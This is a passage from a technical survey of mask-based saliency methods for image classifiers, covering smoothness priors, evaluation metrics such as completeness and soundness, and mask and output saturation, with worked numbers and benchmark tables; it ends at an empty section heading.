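Now suppose the image contains a 24 × 24 pixel object that exactly fills nine blocks, and each of its 576 pixels contributes +0.01. Removing the object lowers the logit by 5.76 whether or not pixels share mask values. When the search could set every pixel separately, removing either the speckle or the object lowered the logit by 0.01 per pixel removed, so the area penalty did not favour the object. With shared values, removing the speckle lowers the logit by 0.001 per pixel removed, while removing the object still lowers it by 0.01.

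The search can do somewhat better by picking the few blocks in which the random signs agree. The most positive of 784 random blocks would typically contribute about 0.25, compared with 0.64 for a block of the object. Larger blocks widen this gap, but only while they fit inside the object. A 32 × 32 block that covers the object also covers 448 unrelated pixels, which the mask can't separate from the object.

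### What each prior rules out

Fong and Vedaldi show two examples of the masks that smoothness is meant to prevent. In a photograph of an espresso, the mask adds intricate swirls along the rim of the cup, and the class probability drops from 0.9964 to zero. In a photograph of a maypole, the mask leaves the pole unchanged and adds sharp, unnatural marks to the sky, and the class probability drops similarly.

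Besides jittering the image, Fong and Vedaldi penalise the mask's total variation. For a mask of zeros and ones, total variation is the length of the boundary between kept and removed pixels. A hundred separate removed pixels have a total boundary of 400 pixel edges, while a 10 × 10 square has a boundary of 40. The penalty therefore favours a single compact region over scattered fragments.

The form of the penalty also affects how sharp the boundary is. Ordinary total variation is 1 for a drop from 1 to 0, whether the drop happens in a single step or in ten steps of 0.1. Fong and Vedaldi cube each difference, so the single step still gives 1, but the ten small steps give 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. This favours wide, gradual transitions, so a blurred edge in one of their masks may be unrelated to how the evidence fades.

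The class score can also outweigh a penalty. The maypole mask came from a search with the same weights on area and roughness as Fong and Vedaldi's standard settings, but with a constant colour as the fill-in and the top five classes as the target. A coarse mask is stricter than a penalty because it can't produce a pattern finer than a cell, however much that pattern would change the class score. Fong and Vedaldi's 28 × 28 grid has the same 784 cells as the example above, and they enlarge it by a factor of eight and then blur it.

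After each step of the search, Sagemüller and Verdier smooth every mask on the ablation path with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each mask value with a weighted average of the values around it. They smooth the gradient in the same way. A filter with a standard deviation of 7 pixels reduces an isolated pixel from 1 to about 0.003 and a line one pixel wide from 1 to about 0.06, but leaves the middle of a large region at 1. The filter therefore suppresses a thin feature nearly as effectively as a speckle, even if the classifier used that feature.

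#### Smooth masks of a fixed area

Penalties raise another difficulty, because class score, area and roughness have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* therefore fixes the area and searches only among masks that are already smooth:

$$m_a=\underset{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \operatorname{area}(m)=a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \Phi(m\otimes x).$$

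Here $a$ is the share of the image that the mask keeps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the family of smooth masks, $m\otimes x$ is the composite image and $\Phi$ is the class score before it is converted to a probability. An extremal perturbation is the smallest smooth mask whose composite image reaches a chosen score, usually that of the original image.

To hold the area fixed, the algorithm sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For a mask of ten pixels that should keep 30%, the list has seven zeros and three ones. If the sorted mask values are six zeros, then 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The algorithm multiplies this error by a weight that starts at 300 and doubles twice during the run, so the final mask has almost exactly the required area.

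An ordinary filter would conflict with this target, because it pulls small kept regions down to intermediate values. The method uses a maximum instead of an average:

$$m(u)=\max_v\, k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

The search adjusts a coarse auxiliary mask $\bar m$. The function $k$ is a bump with height 1 at its centre, flat in the middle and falling gradually towards its edge. Each point that $\bar m$ keeps becomes a whole bump, and the final mask takes the highest bump at each position. A point set to 1 stays at 1, and a lemma guarantees that the mask never changes more steeply than the bump itself. (In practice the search uses a soft version of the maximum, since a true maximum gives it a gradient for only one point at a time.)

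Masks in this family can contain several separate regions, but each fully kept region must be at least as large as one bump. The 2019 paper presents the method as having no tunable settings. Sagemüller and Verdier object that its examples rely on at least five fixed numerical constants. The width of the bump is also a choice, and it determines the smallest detail a mask can show.

Fixing the area makes masks of different sizes comparable. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks produced higher class scores, up to the size at which the score matched the original. A classifier that accumulates evidence would behave this way, although a larger mask also gives the search more room for artefacts. A smooth mask can still produce a composite that the classifier scores above the original. On a photograph of a porcupine, for example, keeping about 15% of the image scored higher than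 keeping all of it.

#### A single closed contour

The most restrictive of these priors comes from Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*. Their search doesn't adjust a grid of values at all. It moves a centre point and changes the shape of one closed outline around it. In the direction $\theta$ from the centre, the outline lies at a distance

$$r(\theta)=r_0+s\tanh\Bigl(\operatorname{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k e^{ik\theta}\Bigr).$$

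The radius $r_0$ describes a circle, the weights $w_k$ add ripples to it, and the tanh function, scaled by $s$, limits their size. The mask is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside. With the method's usual setting, $K=5$, the mask depends on 13 numbers, compared with 50,176 for a mask that sets every pixel separately. A further penalty, $\sum_k k^2|w_k|^2$, penalises the fifth ripple 25 times as heavily as the first at equal strength, and a large coefficient on this penalty keeps the outline close to a circle.

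A contour described by 13 numbers can't produce pixel-level speckle. But a straight line from the centre to any point of the region must stay inside the region, which rules out holes, deep notches and separate pieces. If a classifier relies on a bird's beak and on a feeder on the other side of the photograph, a single contour must either leave out one cue or include the space between them. Karimzadeh and colleagues report that their contours do worse than dense masks on fine-grained classes and may include uninformative pixels.

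An extension uses several contours, but the user has to choose how many. Elongated objects remain a problem, and in one of the paper's examples four contours fail to cover the objects that matter.

The results for the single contour are mixed. On 100 COCO images with a ResNet-50 classifier, 60% of the contour map's total value fell within the annotated objects, compared with 51% for extremal-perturbation masks. On 100 ImageNet images, the figure was 78% for contours and 81% for extremal perturbations.

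Karimzadeh and colleagues also claim a positive faithfulness correlation on DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Faithfulness here measures whether disturbing the highly rated regions lowers the prediction. Their main results give a correlation of 0.045, but a second set gives −0.033, with a confidence interval from −0.118 to 0.051. The data therefore don't establish that the tidier shape follows the network's evidence better. In one demonstration, contours that started from nine different positions all ended on the same object. This suggests the search is stable, but runs also agree more easily when a mask has so few possible shapes.

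### Lost detail and merged cues

If a cue is narrower than the narrowest shape a mask can contain, the mask must either omit the cue or cover some of its surroundings too. Suppose a classifier relies on a line 3 pixels wide and 100 pixels long, and the mask can't contain anything narrower than 16 pixels. The line has an area of 300 pixels, but a mask that covers it has an area of at least 1,600. An auditor who treated the whole masked area as evidence would overestimate the evidence's area more than fivefold and might count objects on either side of the line as evidence.

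Smoothing can also merge separate cues into one. Suppose the classifier uses an animal's two eyes, which are 12 pixels apart. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 7 pixels spreads each eye into a bump of height 1. The bumps add up to 1 + 0.23 = 1.23 at either eye and 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38 halfway between them. The map now peaks at a point between the eyes, which the classifier did not use. Two equal bumps merge into a single peak whenever the distance between them is no more than twice the standard deviation, here 14 pixels.

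A peak merged from two cues is a problem for any method that reads a saliency map by its brightest point, such as the pointing game. If the cues are the two eyes of one animal, the point still lands on the right object and counts as a hit. If they are two small objects side by side, the point may land on the background between them.

### Why a smooth mask slides into a corner

A smoothness prior can also move a mask far from the evidence. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a pixel at the image border has no neighbour beyond it. Where a kept region touches the border, that part of its outline therefore adds nothing to the penalty.

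A mask that must keep a fixed area $A$ has less boundary to count when it sits against the edge of the image. A disc inside the image has radius $\sqrt{A/\pi}$ and a boundary of length $2\sqrt{\pi A}$. A half-disc against one edge has a larger radius, but only its curved part counts, and this part has length $\sqrt{2\pi A}$. A quarter-disc in a corner has a boundary of length $\sqrt{\pi A}$, half that of the full disc. For an area of 5,000 pixels, about a tenth of a 224 × 224 image, the three lengths are 251, 177 and 125 pixels.

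If the search adds a penalty of 0.001 to its objective for each pixel of boundary, moving the region from the middle of the image to a corner reduces the penalty by about 0.125. If the move lowers the class probability by less than that, the corner mask scores better overall, even though it covers less of the evidence. This is most likely when many different parts of the image are each enough to preserve the classification. Moving a small disc the first few steps from the middle towards the frame doesn't reduce the penalty, so a gradient search might never reach the corner. A heavily smoothed mask has wide, faint edges that reach the frame early, so moving it can reduce the penalty from the start.

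Sagemüller and Verdier found a case of this in a photograph of a dog. They optimised a retaining path, and their saliency map was the last mask on it that still kept the label. With strong smoothing, the mask shrank to a single spot and moved into a corner of the image. It still covered enough of the dog's head to keep the label, but its maximum lay outside the dog, in front of the nose.

They think the mask moved to the corner because three quarters of its gradient then falls outside the image, which reduces its total variation. That fraction assumes the spot keeps its radius as it moves, in which case it would also lose three quarters of its area. An ablation path fixes the area at each moment, so the saving is the one half calculated above. Their algorithm doesn't explicitly penalise total variation, but its repeated Gaussian filtering can have a similar effect. Each pass spreads mask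 values across the boundary of the kept region, and a region in a corner has less boundary to lose them through, as long as the filter doesn't count the space outside the frame as removed.

The same drift affected their benchmark results. They ran the pointing game on 100 images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC, another collection of annotated photographs, using paths optimised for the contrastive score. A window is a final step that suppresses the saliency map near the image borders.

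| Setting | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 71.4% | 26.5% |
| 2-pixel filter, no window | 73.8% | 38.8% |
| 7-pixel filter, no window | 52.4% | 32.5% |
| 7-pixel filter, with window | 76.4% | 40.6% |

With the wider filter, accuracy on PASCAL VOC fell well below that of always pointing at the centre of the image. The recovery with the window supports the explanation that the maxima had drifted to the borders. It also shows that the heavily smoothed masks still contained useful information further inside the image, which the brightest point alone did not reveal.

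The window is an assumption about where objects are. Sagemüller and Verdier acknowledge that it prevents the method from properly locating objects near the border. The window would be a poor choice for an auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of its training photographs, because it would suppress evidence of that reliance.

The effect of the image border depends on the smoothness prior. Extremal Contours calculates the area from the outline itself, including any part that extends beyond the image, so moving a contour past the edge does not reduce its area penalty.

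### Completeness and soundness

When smoothing lowers a mask's score, the mask may have lost evidence or an adversarial pattern that had inflated the score. To examine both possibilities, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) proposes running the search for the label the classifier chose and also for labels it considered unlikely. If the search can produce an equally convincing mask for a wrong label, its mask for the right one is weak evidence.

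Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to label $a$ on the original image. To score a mask $m$ for that label, they use the insertion test, restoring pixels to a grey image in order of mask value. Let $g(x,a,m)$ be the average probability of $a$ in this test. Completeness $\alpha$ and soundness $\beta$ are then

$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{\max(g,\varepsilon_1)}{f},\,1\right\},\qquad \beta=\min\left\{\frac{\max(f,\varepsilon_2)}{g},\,1\right\}.$$

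The thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ stop tiny probabilities from dominating the result. Completeness is high if the mask can reproduce a probability the classifier assigned. Soundness is high if the mask doesn't produce a much greater probability than the classifier assigned. Each score is the worst value over the tested labels for each image, averaged over images.

In one of their photographs, the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. When masks made with a weak total-variation penalty are applied, these probabilities average 0.70 for the desk mask and 0.29 for the computer mask. Completeness is perfect, but soundness is below one half because the second mask more than doubles the probability of an unlikely label. With a penalty ten times as strong, the averages are 0.65 and 0.15. Completeness falls only to 0.97, while soundness rises to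 almost 0.9.

Gupta and colleagues then tested two smoothness priors on a ResNet-18 classifier and ImageNet photographs. They optimised each mask either at full resolution or on a 56 × 56 grid that they enlarged four times, with and without a total-variation penalty. During the search, a random training image served as the fill-in. They scored the masks for the two most probable labels, with these results:

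| Smoothness prior | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Enlargement | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Total variation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The gain in soundness is large. This test counts any original probability below 0.1 as 0.1, so for an unlikely label, a soundness of 0.19 means the mask raises the label's average probability to about 0.53. With a soundness of 0.75, the average would be about 0.13.

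Smoothing lowers completeness from 0.97 to 0.71. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss as slight, which fits some of their other results better than this one. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, completeness was 0.84 with both priors, 0.86 without enlargement and 0.87 with a weaker total-variation penalty. But that test used a different network, different thresholds and more labels, and it had no setting without smoothing. On CIFAR-100, a collection of very small images in 100 classes, the strongest penalty lowered completeness from 0.80 to 0.55. The size of the reduction evidently depends on the images, the network and the strength of the prior.

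The 0.26 drop in completeness may overstate how much evidence smoothing removes. The unsmoothed search could make an unlikely label look probable, and it presumably used similar patterns to support the correct label. Smoothing would remove those patterns along with any fine detail that the classifier really used. The completeness score combines the two losses, so the drop is better read as an upper limit on the evidence lost.

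Smoothing doesn't guarantee soundness either. In another example, a classifier gave a small photograph a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". Even with a total-variation penalty, the search found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71.

High soundness also doesn't show that a mask is informative. A method can get a good score by returning the same mask for every label, because it then never produces a mask to justify an unlikely label. Gupta and colleagues point out that Phang and colleagues' mask network does this, since it doesn't receive a label as input. When they made their own method reuse the correct label's mask for every label, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness didn't fall.

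An over-smooth mask could benefit for a similar reason, because a mask with few possible shapes will change little from one label to the next. Gupta and colleagues included a baseline mask that was simply a smooth spot in the centre of the image, made without reference to the classifier. On Imagenette it reached a completeness of 0.64 and a soundness of 0.71, better than the 0.57 and 0.60 reached by masks from a popular reimplementation of Fong and Vedaldi's method. When they cropped the photographs to their corners, so that objects were no longer central, the spot's scores fell to 0.50 and 0.54.

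### Evidence that isn't shaped like an object

The argument for smooth masks is that objects in photographs usually occupy connected regions, and the parts that identify them, such as faces and wheels, are usually many pixels wide. Fong and Vedaldi add that what an explanation means depends on what the changes to the image mean, and that simple, regular masks are closer to natural changes than intricate masks are. Sagemüller and Verdier take the success of existing methods in the pointing game as a sign that classifiers rely significantly on confined features of real objects. If they are right, a smoothness prior will exclude artefacts more often than it excludes evidence.

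Gupta and colleagues prove that smoothness can help even where there are no objects. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with $d$ inputs and two possible labels. The contributions of the inputs add up to at least $\gamma$ in favour of the correct label, and a mask keeps some inputs and sets the rest to zero. If any set of inputs is allowed, a mask can support the wrong label by keeping only the inputs that favour it. Suppose instead that we shuffle the inputs into a random order and allow only masks that keep one unbroken interval. For intervals whose length is of the order of

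$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta},$$

the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that none of them supports the wrong label. An interval of the order of $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ is already enough to support the correct one with the same probability. The reason is that a long stretch of shuffled inputs is a fair sample of all the inputs, so its total tends to have the same sign as the overall total.

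The theorem gives a precise reason to restrict the shape of a mask, but the mask it describes locates nothing. After the shuffle, one long interval is about as good as another, so the position of the interval that the search returns does not show which inputs mattered. The same is true of the photograph with random pixel signs, where a search for a smooth mask of a fixed area would still return one or more neat regions. An investigator who believed that the evidence must be compact would have no reason to doubt them.

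Thin structures are a more practical exception. In *SSplain*, Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) study a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants. Doctors judge its severity by how wide and twisted the retinal blood vessels are, and the classifier's input is an image processed to show the vessels on a black background. Sunger and colleagues report that extremal perturbations, with their Gaussian smoothing, select disconnected regions and fail to preserve the structure of the vessels.

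Their own method, SSplain, still penalises total variation, but it allows mask values above zero in at most half of the vessel pixels and nowhere else. The evidence can then be smooth along a vessel without spreading across the background. SSplain finds the mask by minimising the classifier's error on the masked image plus the total-variation penalty. It alternates between gradient steps and a correction that keeps the highest-valued vessel pixels and sets all other pixels in the mask to zero.

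On 100 test images, SSplain's highest-rated pixels formed longer connected stretches of vessel than those of nine other methods. The classifier was also more accurate when Sunger and colleagues restored pixels in SSplain's order. SSplain's maps agreed better with the measured width and curvature of the vessels, although its objective includes neither quantity. That agreement is encouraging, but width and curvature are signs that doctors use, and the classifier may use others.

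The comparison with extremal perturbations also doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. SSplain replaces removed pixels with black, whereas the extremal perturbations in this test used a blurred fill-in, which spreads a vessel's brightness into the background around it. The different fill-ins could explain some of the difference between the maps. With a black fill-in, restricting the mask to vessels doesn't change SSplain's masked image, because background pixels are black whether the mask keeps or removes them.

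SSplain could replace the general expectation about objects with a specific one about vessels only because another program had already traced the vessels. Sunger and colleagues note that their method depends on the quality of that tracing. If the tracing misses a vessel, neither the classifier nor the mask can use it. Investigators rarely have a comparable list of the pixels where evidence could lie in an ordinary photograph, and making one would require guessing what the classifier uses.

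## Premature saturation: mask values fixed too early

A smoothness prior leaves many mask values between 0 and 1, but most searches also push values towards 0 or 1. A mask value is saturated when it reaches either one. Designers usually want saturation at the end of a search. Saturation is premature if values become fixed near 0 or 1 before the search has found which pixels matter, because the finished mask may then keep values set by chance in the first few steps.

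"Premature saturation" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. Sagemüller and Verdier write only of "mask saturation", and Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, describe a broader failure in which a mask search gets stuck at a bad local optimum. Output saturation is a separate problem in which the classifier's probability comes so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient nearly vanishes. Mask saturation and output saturation can both stall a search, but they need different remedies.

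### Why a mask should end near 0 and 1

Sagemüller and Verdier push their mask values towards 0 and 1 because intermediate values can leave a person semi-transparent rather than partly hidden, which may mislead a classifier.

Intermediate values also make the mask's area hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier recognises an object of 5,000 pixels equally well at half contrast. A preservation search can then keep the whole object at a mask value of about 0.5, and the area penalty counts only 2,500 pixels. Displaying only values above 0.5 would show the entire object if its mask value were 0.51 and none of it if the value were 0.49.

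### How an early lead becomes permanent

Some searches adjust an unbounded number $w$ for each pixel and convert it to a mask value with the sigmoid function, $m=\sigma(w)=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is the gradient with respect to $m$ multiplied by $m(1-m)$. This factor is 0.25 at $m=0.5$, 0.09 at $m=0.9$ and 0.0099 at $m=0.99$. For the same gradient with respect to $m$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is therefore about 25 times smaller for a pixel at 0.99 than for an undecided pixel at 0.5.

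Saturated mask values are correspondingly slow to recover. If the objective starts to pull a value down with constant strength, plain gradient descent needs about eight times as many steps to reach 0.5 from 0.99 as from 0.9, and about 76 times as many from 0.999. Adam partly compensates, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. A search that adjusts mask values directly and clips them to the range 0 to 1 avoids this problem, because a value can leave the limit as soon as its gradient changes sign.

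A slow return only matters if the early values were wrong. Some are likely to be, because the first gradients come from composites that may look nothing like the final one, and many searches add random shifts, noise or fill-ins. Suppose pixels A and B both start at 0.5, and only A is real evidence. A random draw puts B ahead by 0.02 on the first step, but the gradient then favours A by 0.003 per step, so A overtakes B within seven steps.

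If an added operation multiplies any difference near one half by 1.2 at every step, B's lead goes from 0.02 to 0.02 × 1.2 − 0.003 = 0.021, then to 0.0222, and reaches about 0.2 after 20 steps, so A never catches up. If the designer had waited ten steps before switching the operation on, A would have been ahead by then and the operation would have increased A's lead.

The area term in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* has a partial safeguard of this kind. The term pulls the highest-ranked share of mask values towards 1 and all others towards 0, so it separates two pixels on either side of the cut-off even if their values differ by only 0.001. This pull acts from the first step, but its weight doubles after one third of the 1,600 steps and again after two thirds, so it is four times as strong at the end as at the beginning.

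### Saturation along an ablation path

The factor of 1.2 in the example comes from Sagemüller and Verdier's method. After a gradient step, they pass every mask value on the ablation path through the function

$$\Pi(m)=\frac12\left(\frac{\tanh\bigl((2m-1)\zeta\bigr)}{\tanh\zeta}+1\right),$$

where $\zeta$ sets the strength. The function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are, moves values below one half towards 0 and moves values above it towards 1. It treats the two ends alike, so it is the same whether 1 means "keep" or "remove".

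At the strength they mostly use, $\zeta=0.8$, the slope is about 1.20 at one half and 0.67 at the ends. Differences between mask values near one half therefore grow by about a fifth per step, while a value near 0 or 1 moves about a third of the remaining distance towards it. Applied alone, the function raises a value from 0.55 to 0.95 in 16 steps. Even a value of 0.505 reaches 0.95 in 29 steps, and the whole search takes about 50.

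In the actual search, the gradient can counteract the saturation function. The starting path fades the photograph evenly, so at each moment all pixels have the same mask value. Saturation followed by the area correction leaves this path unchanged and can only enlarge differences that other steps have created. A gradient step can move the most strongly affected pixel by up to 0.7, whereas saturation at this strength never moves a value by more than about 0.04, so a strong gradient can override it. Where a pixel's gradient is less than about 5% of the strongest, saturation can have the larger effect, and an early chance difference in the pixel's value is more likely to last.

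The stopping rule is another possible cause. Sagemüller and Verdier's pseudocode repeats the loop while the path "is not sufficiently saturated". A high strength could satisfy that condition before the gradient has had much effect. At $\zeta=2$, for example, the function alone raises a value of 0.55 above 0.95 in four steps. This explanation is an inference from the pseudocode, and Sagemüller and Verdier don't report a search that ended too early for this reason.

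They report one comparison with and without saturation, using the pointing game on 100 images from each dataset. Both settings use the contrastive score, a 7-pixel filter and a window that suppresses the image borders.

| Saturation strength | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76.4% | 48.9% | 40.6% | 26.7% |
| 0 (off) | 80.5% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 31.0% |

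The search without saturation did better in three of the four columns, but the test is too small to support a firm conclusion. The benchmark computes accuracy for each class and averages over all classes, counting any class missing from the sample as 0%. COCO has 80 classes and PASCAL VOC has 20, so if a class appears in only one of the 100 images, a single hit or miss moves the COCO score by 1.25 points and the VOC score by 5. The two settings differ by 5.6 and 4.1 points.

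The lower pointing game scores are compatible with premature saturation, but even a reliable difference wouldn't demonstrate it, because there is another possible explanation. The pointing game considers only the brightest point in a mask. Saturation gives many pixels nearly the same top value, so that point becomes less informative even if the masked region is right.

### When the class probability stops responding

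A classifier's output probability saturates in the same way as a sigmoid mask. If the classifier gives a class the probability $p$, the slope of $p$ with respect to that class's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is again 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. When a sigmoid mask value and the class probability are both 0.99, the product of their slopes is about 0.0001, which is about 640 times smaller than when both are 0.5.

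Suppose two preservation masks give class probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999. The odds for the class are 99 to 1 with the first mask and 999 to 1 with the second, so the second preserves much stronger evidence. But an objective that uses the probability scores the second mask only 0.009 better. If the area penalty for keeping the whole image is 1, keeping an extra 1% of the image adds a penalty of 0.01, which cancels that advantage. Near probability 1, the objective therefore favours a better mask only slightly, if at all, over the first sufficient one the search finds.

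A deletion search can also get stuck at the start. If the classifier gives the original photograph a probability of 0.9999, removing a few pixels hardly changes the class term, while the area penalty favours restoring them. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by deleting a central disc, which removes most of the class score. The class term is nearly flat there too, but the area penalty can shrink the disc until the probability starts to rise and the gradient becomes informative.

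A common remedy is to optimise the logit (the class score before it is converted to a probability), which doesn't flatten out as the probability approaches 1. With one competing class held fixed, the two preservation masks above would differ by 2.3 in their logits. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* uses the logit. But a logit has no natural upper limit, so the search can keep raising it far beyond its value on the original photograph. Optimising one class's logit also doesn't take the other classes into account. If one mask gives "cat" a logit of 10 and "dog" 2, and another gives "cat" 12 and "dog" 13, optimising the cat logit selects the second mask, even though it gives "cat" a probability of about 0.27 and the first gives it more than 0.999.

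Taking the logarithm of the probability fixes only one end. The slope of $-\log p$ with respect to the logit has size $1-p$, which is large when the class is unlikely and small when it is nearly certain. Suhail and colleagues use this term in EXP-CAM with a weight $\lambda_{CE}$. They combine it with a second term, weighted by $\lambda_{KL}$, that penalises differences between the classifier's full set of probabilities on the masked and original images. If these were the only two terms, the best possible class probability on the masked image would be

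$$p=\frac{\lambda_{CE}+\lambda_{KL}\,p_0}{\lambda_{CE}+\lambda_{KL}},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability on the original. For their window-shade photograph, the weights are 25 and 7.5 and $p_0$ is 0.22, which gives 0.82. The reported value is 0.78. For a photograph of zucchini the formula gives 0.90 and the reported value is 0.89, and for a jackfruit the figures are 0.96 and 0.92. For the Granny Smith apples they are much further apart, 0.95 and 0.62, so other terms matter as well. But in the first three cases the masked image is about as confident as the chosen weights would make it. This weakens the explanation that confidence rises because the mask removes distracting background.

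Trędowicz and colleagues avoid rewarding excess confidence by penalising the squared difference from the original output. This penalty is also nearly flat close to zero, so small losses of confidence have almost no effect on the search, unlike large ones. With their published weight on the mask's budget, an error of 0.01 in the probability adds no more to the loss than a budget increase of 0.005% of the image, or two to three pixels. An error of 0.1 adds as much as about 250 pixels.

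### Binarisation penalties

A designer can penalise intermediate mask values instead of transforming the mask after each step. EXP-CAM penalises $\|m-m^2\|_1$, the sum of $m(1-m)$ over the pixels. Each pixel contributes 0.25 at $m=0.5$ and nothing at 0 or 1. The slope is $1-2m$, so the penalty does not push a pixel at exactly 0.5 and pushes hardest on pixels that are already close to 0 or 1. It therefore does little to move pixels near 0.5 in either direction, but holds a pixel in place once it is near 0 or 1.

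How firmly the binarisation penalty holds mask values near 0 or 1 depends on the other weights. In five published examples, its weight ranges from 0.3 to 3, and the weight on the area penalty ranges from 5.3 to 80. Near 0, both penalties push a pixel down, and on the formulas as written the binarisation penalty adds between 2% and 26% to the pull of the area penalty. Near 1, it opposes the area penalty but is weaker in all five examples. At these weights, the binarisation penalty is unlikely to lock in an accidental arrangement by itself.

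Suhail and colleagues combine it with a straight-through estimator. The program rounds each soft mask value to 0 or 1 before building the composite image, but computes the gradient as if it had not rounded them. A pixel with a soft value of 0.45, for example, is removed from the composite but can still receive a gradient that raises its value to 0.55 a few steps later, so that it reappears. The classifier therefore gets a binary mask from the start, while the mask values can still change. However, the gradient is less reliable because it describes the effect of a very small change in the mask value, whereas the rounded value jumps between 0 and 1.

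*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) applies the same binarisation penalty to medical images. The penalty produces sharp mask boundaries whether or not the classifier relied on them, though the paper presents this sharpness as an advantage over fuzzier maps. As with EXP-CAM, masking raises the classifier's average confidence, from 85% to 96% on breast tissue slides and from 75% to 93% on skin lesion photographs.

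The search by Trędowicz and colleagues produces nearly binary masks with no such penalty. It gives each pixel a non-negative number, scales these numbers so that their average equals a budget $\alpha$, and caps them at 1. Because of the scaling, raising one pixel's number lowers the values of the others. The budget and all pixel values start at 0.25.

A pixel whose scaled number reaches 3 gets a mask value of 1, and the cut-off blocks its direct gradient. In principle, this early saturation can be reversed, because the search also penalises the budget, $\alpha$, which pushes it down. If $\alpha$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and the pixel's share stays the same, its number falls from 3 to 0.6 and its mask value can respond again. With class probability as the target, the final budget averaged 1.7% of the image for a small vision transformer, so the reduction can be large.

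Another problem with near-binary masks, whether their values were fixed early or late, is that they rank very few pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top-ranked 10% of each image and estimated the remaining pixels from their surroundings. On 100 images, the average class probability was 79.6% with masks from a 50-step search and 73.1% with masks from a 500-step search. They explain that longer searches give sparser masks. If a mask fully keeps only 2% of the image, the other 8% must come from pixels whose values are almost tied at 0. The lower score after 500 steps is therefore poor evidence that the longer search found a worse region.

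### Averaging gradients over partial masks

Qi and colleagues attack the problem through the gradient. Their method, I-GOS, borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique that adds up a classifier's gradients along a straight line from a fill-in to the original image. At each step, I-GOS computes

$$\nabla^{IG} f_c(m)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(\tfrac{s}{S}m)\bigr)}{\partial m},$$

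where $\tilde{x}(\cdot)$ is the composite image for a given mask and $S$ is usually 20. The program scales the current mask to 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of its values, takes the gradient for each composite, and averages the results. The area and roughness penalties keep their ordinary gradients.

Averaging the gradient helps when the output is saturated. Suppose the logit rises steadily from −7 to 7 as the mask goes from zero to full strength. At full strength, the probability is 0.999 and its slope with respect to the logit is about 0.0009. Averaged over the whole range, the slope is about 0.07, because some partial composites have probabilities near one half, where the slope is largest. In a deletion search, the composite with everything removed already has a very low class score, so Qi and colleagues speculate that moving towards it may lead past local optima where a search using the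 ordinary gradient would stop.

They compared the final objective values on VGG19, a convolutional network, with 28 × 28 masks. I-GOS reached a lower value than Fong and Vedaldi's search at all three penalty strengths tested: 0.22 against 0.33, 0.37 against 0.49, and 0.61 against 0.68. Fong and Vedaldi's search had therefore missed solutions that were better by its own objective. I-GOS took 13 steps on average, while Fong and Vedaldi's search had a limit of 500.

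A lower objective value doesn't guarantee a better explanation. With the weakest penalties, the insertion scores were almost equal (0.542 and 0.534), even though the objective values clearly differed. I-GOS also adds random noise to the image while it computes the average, and at full resolution this noise seems to account for most of its advantage. Its insertion score there was 0.525 with noise and 0.419 without, compared with 0.416 for the ordinary search. On the 28 × 28 grid, I-GOS kept most of its lead without the noise.

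The method also takes its gradients from the half-blended images that mask saturation is meant to avoid. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it still sometimes stops at a local optimum, and that it usually works badly when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. Output saturation at the low end may partly explain the poor results at low confidence, since a probability below 0.01 also has a slope below 0.01.

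A stuck search is also difficult to recognise from its mask. The ordinary search highlighted a person in a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, and grass in a photograph of an impala. Qi and colleagues regard both as bad local optima. They may be right, but the classifier could also have used the person or the grass as context, because people often appear on boats and impalas often stand in grass. Repeating the search from different starting masks would help distinguish these explanations.

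In *iGOS++* (2020), Khorram, Lawson and Li extend the method by optimising a deletion mask and a preservation mask together. They multiply the two and require the product to be small and smooth. An added smoothness term discourages the mask from changing where the image doesn't. Because the product must also help preserve the class score, a mask that lowers the score by accident early in optimisation is less likely to satisfy the whole objective.

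Sometimes no single mask is the right answer. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the research group behind I-GOS, reports that for a significant number of images, several different combinations of regions lead the classifier to a confident prediction. A search that fixes mask values early will return one of these combinations without showing that others exist. The group therefore developed structured attention graphs, which show how confidence changes with different combinations of coarse regions. The method uses beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each stage instead of one. In the group's user studies, people understood the classifier's decisions better with these graphs than with ordinary heatmaps, but needed more time.

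### Optimising masks of every size

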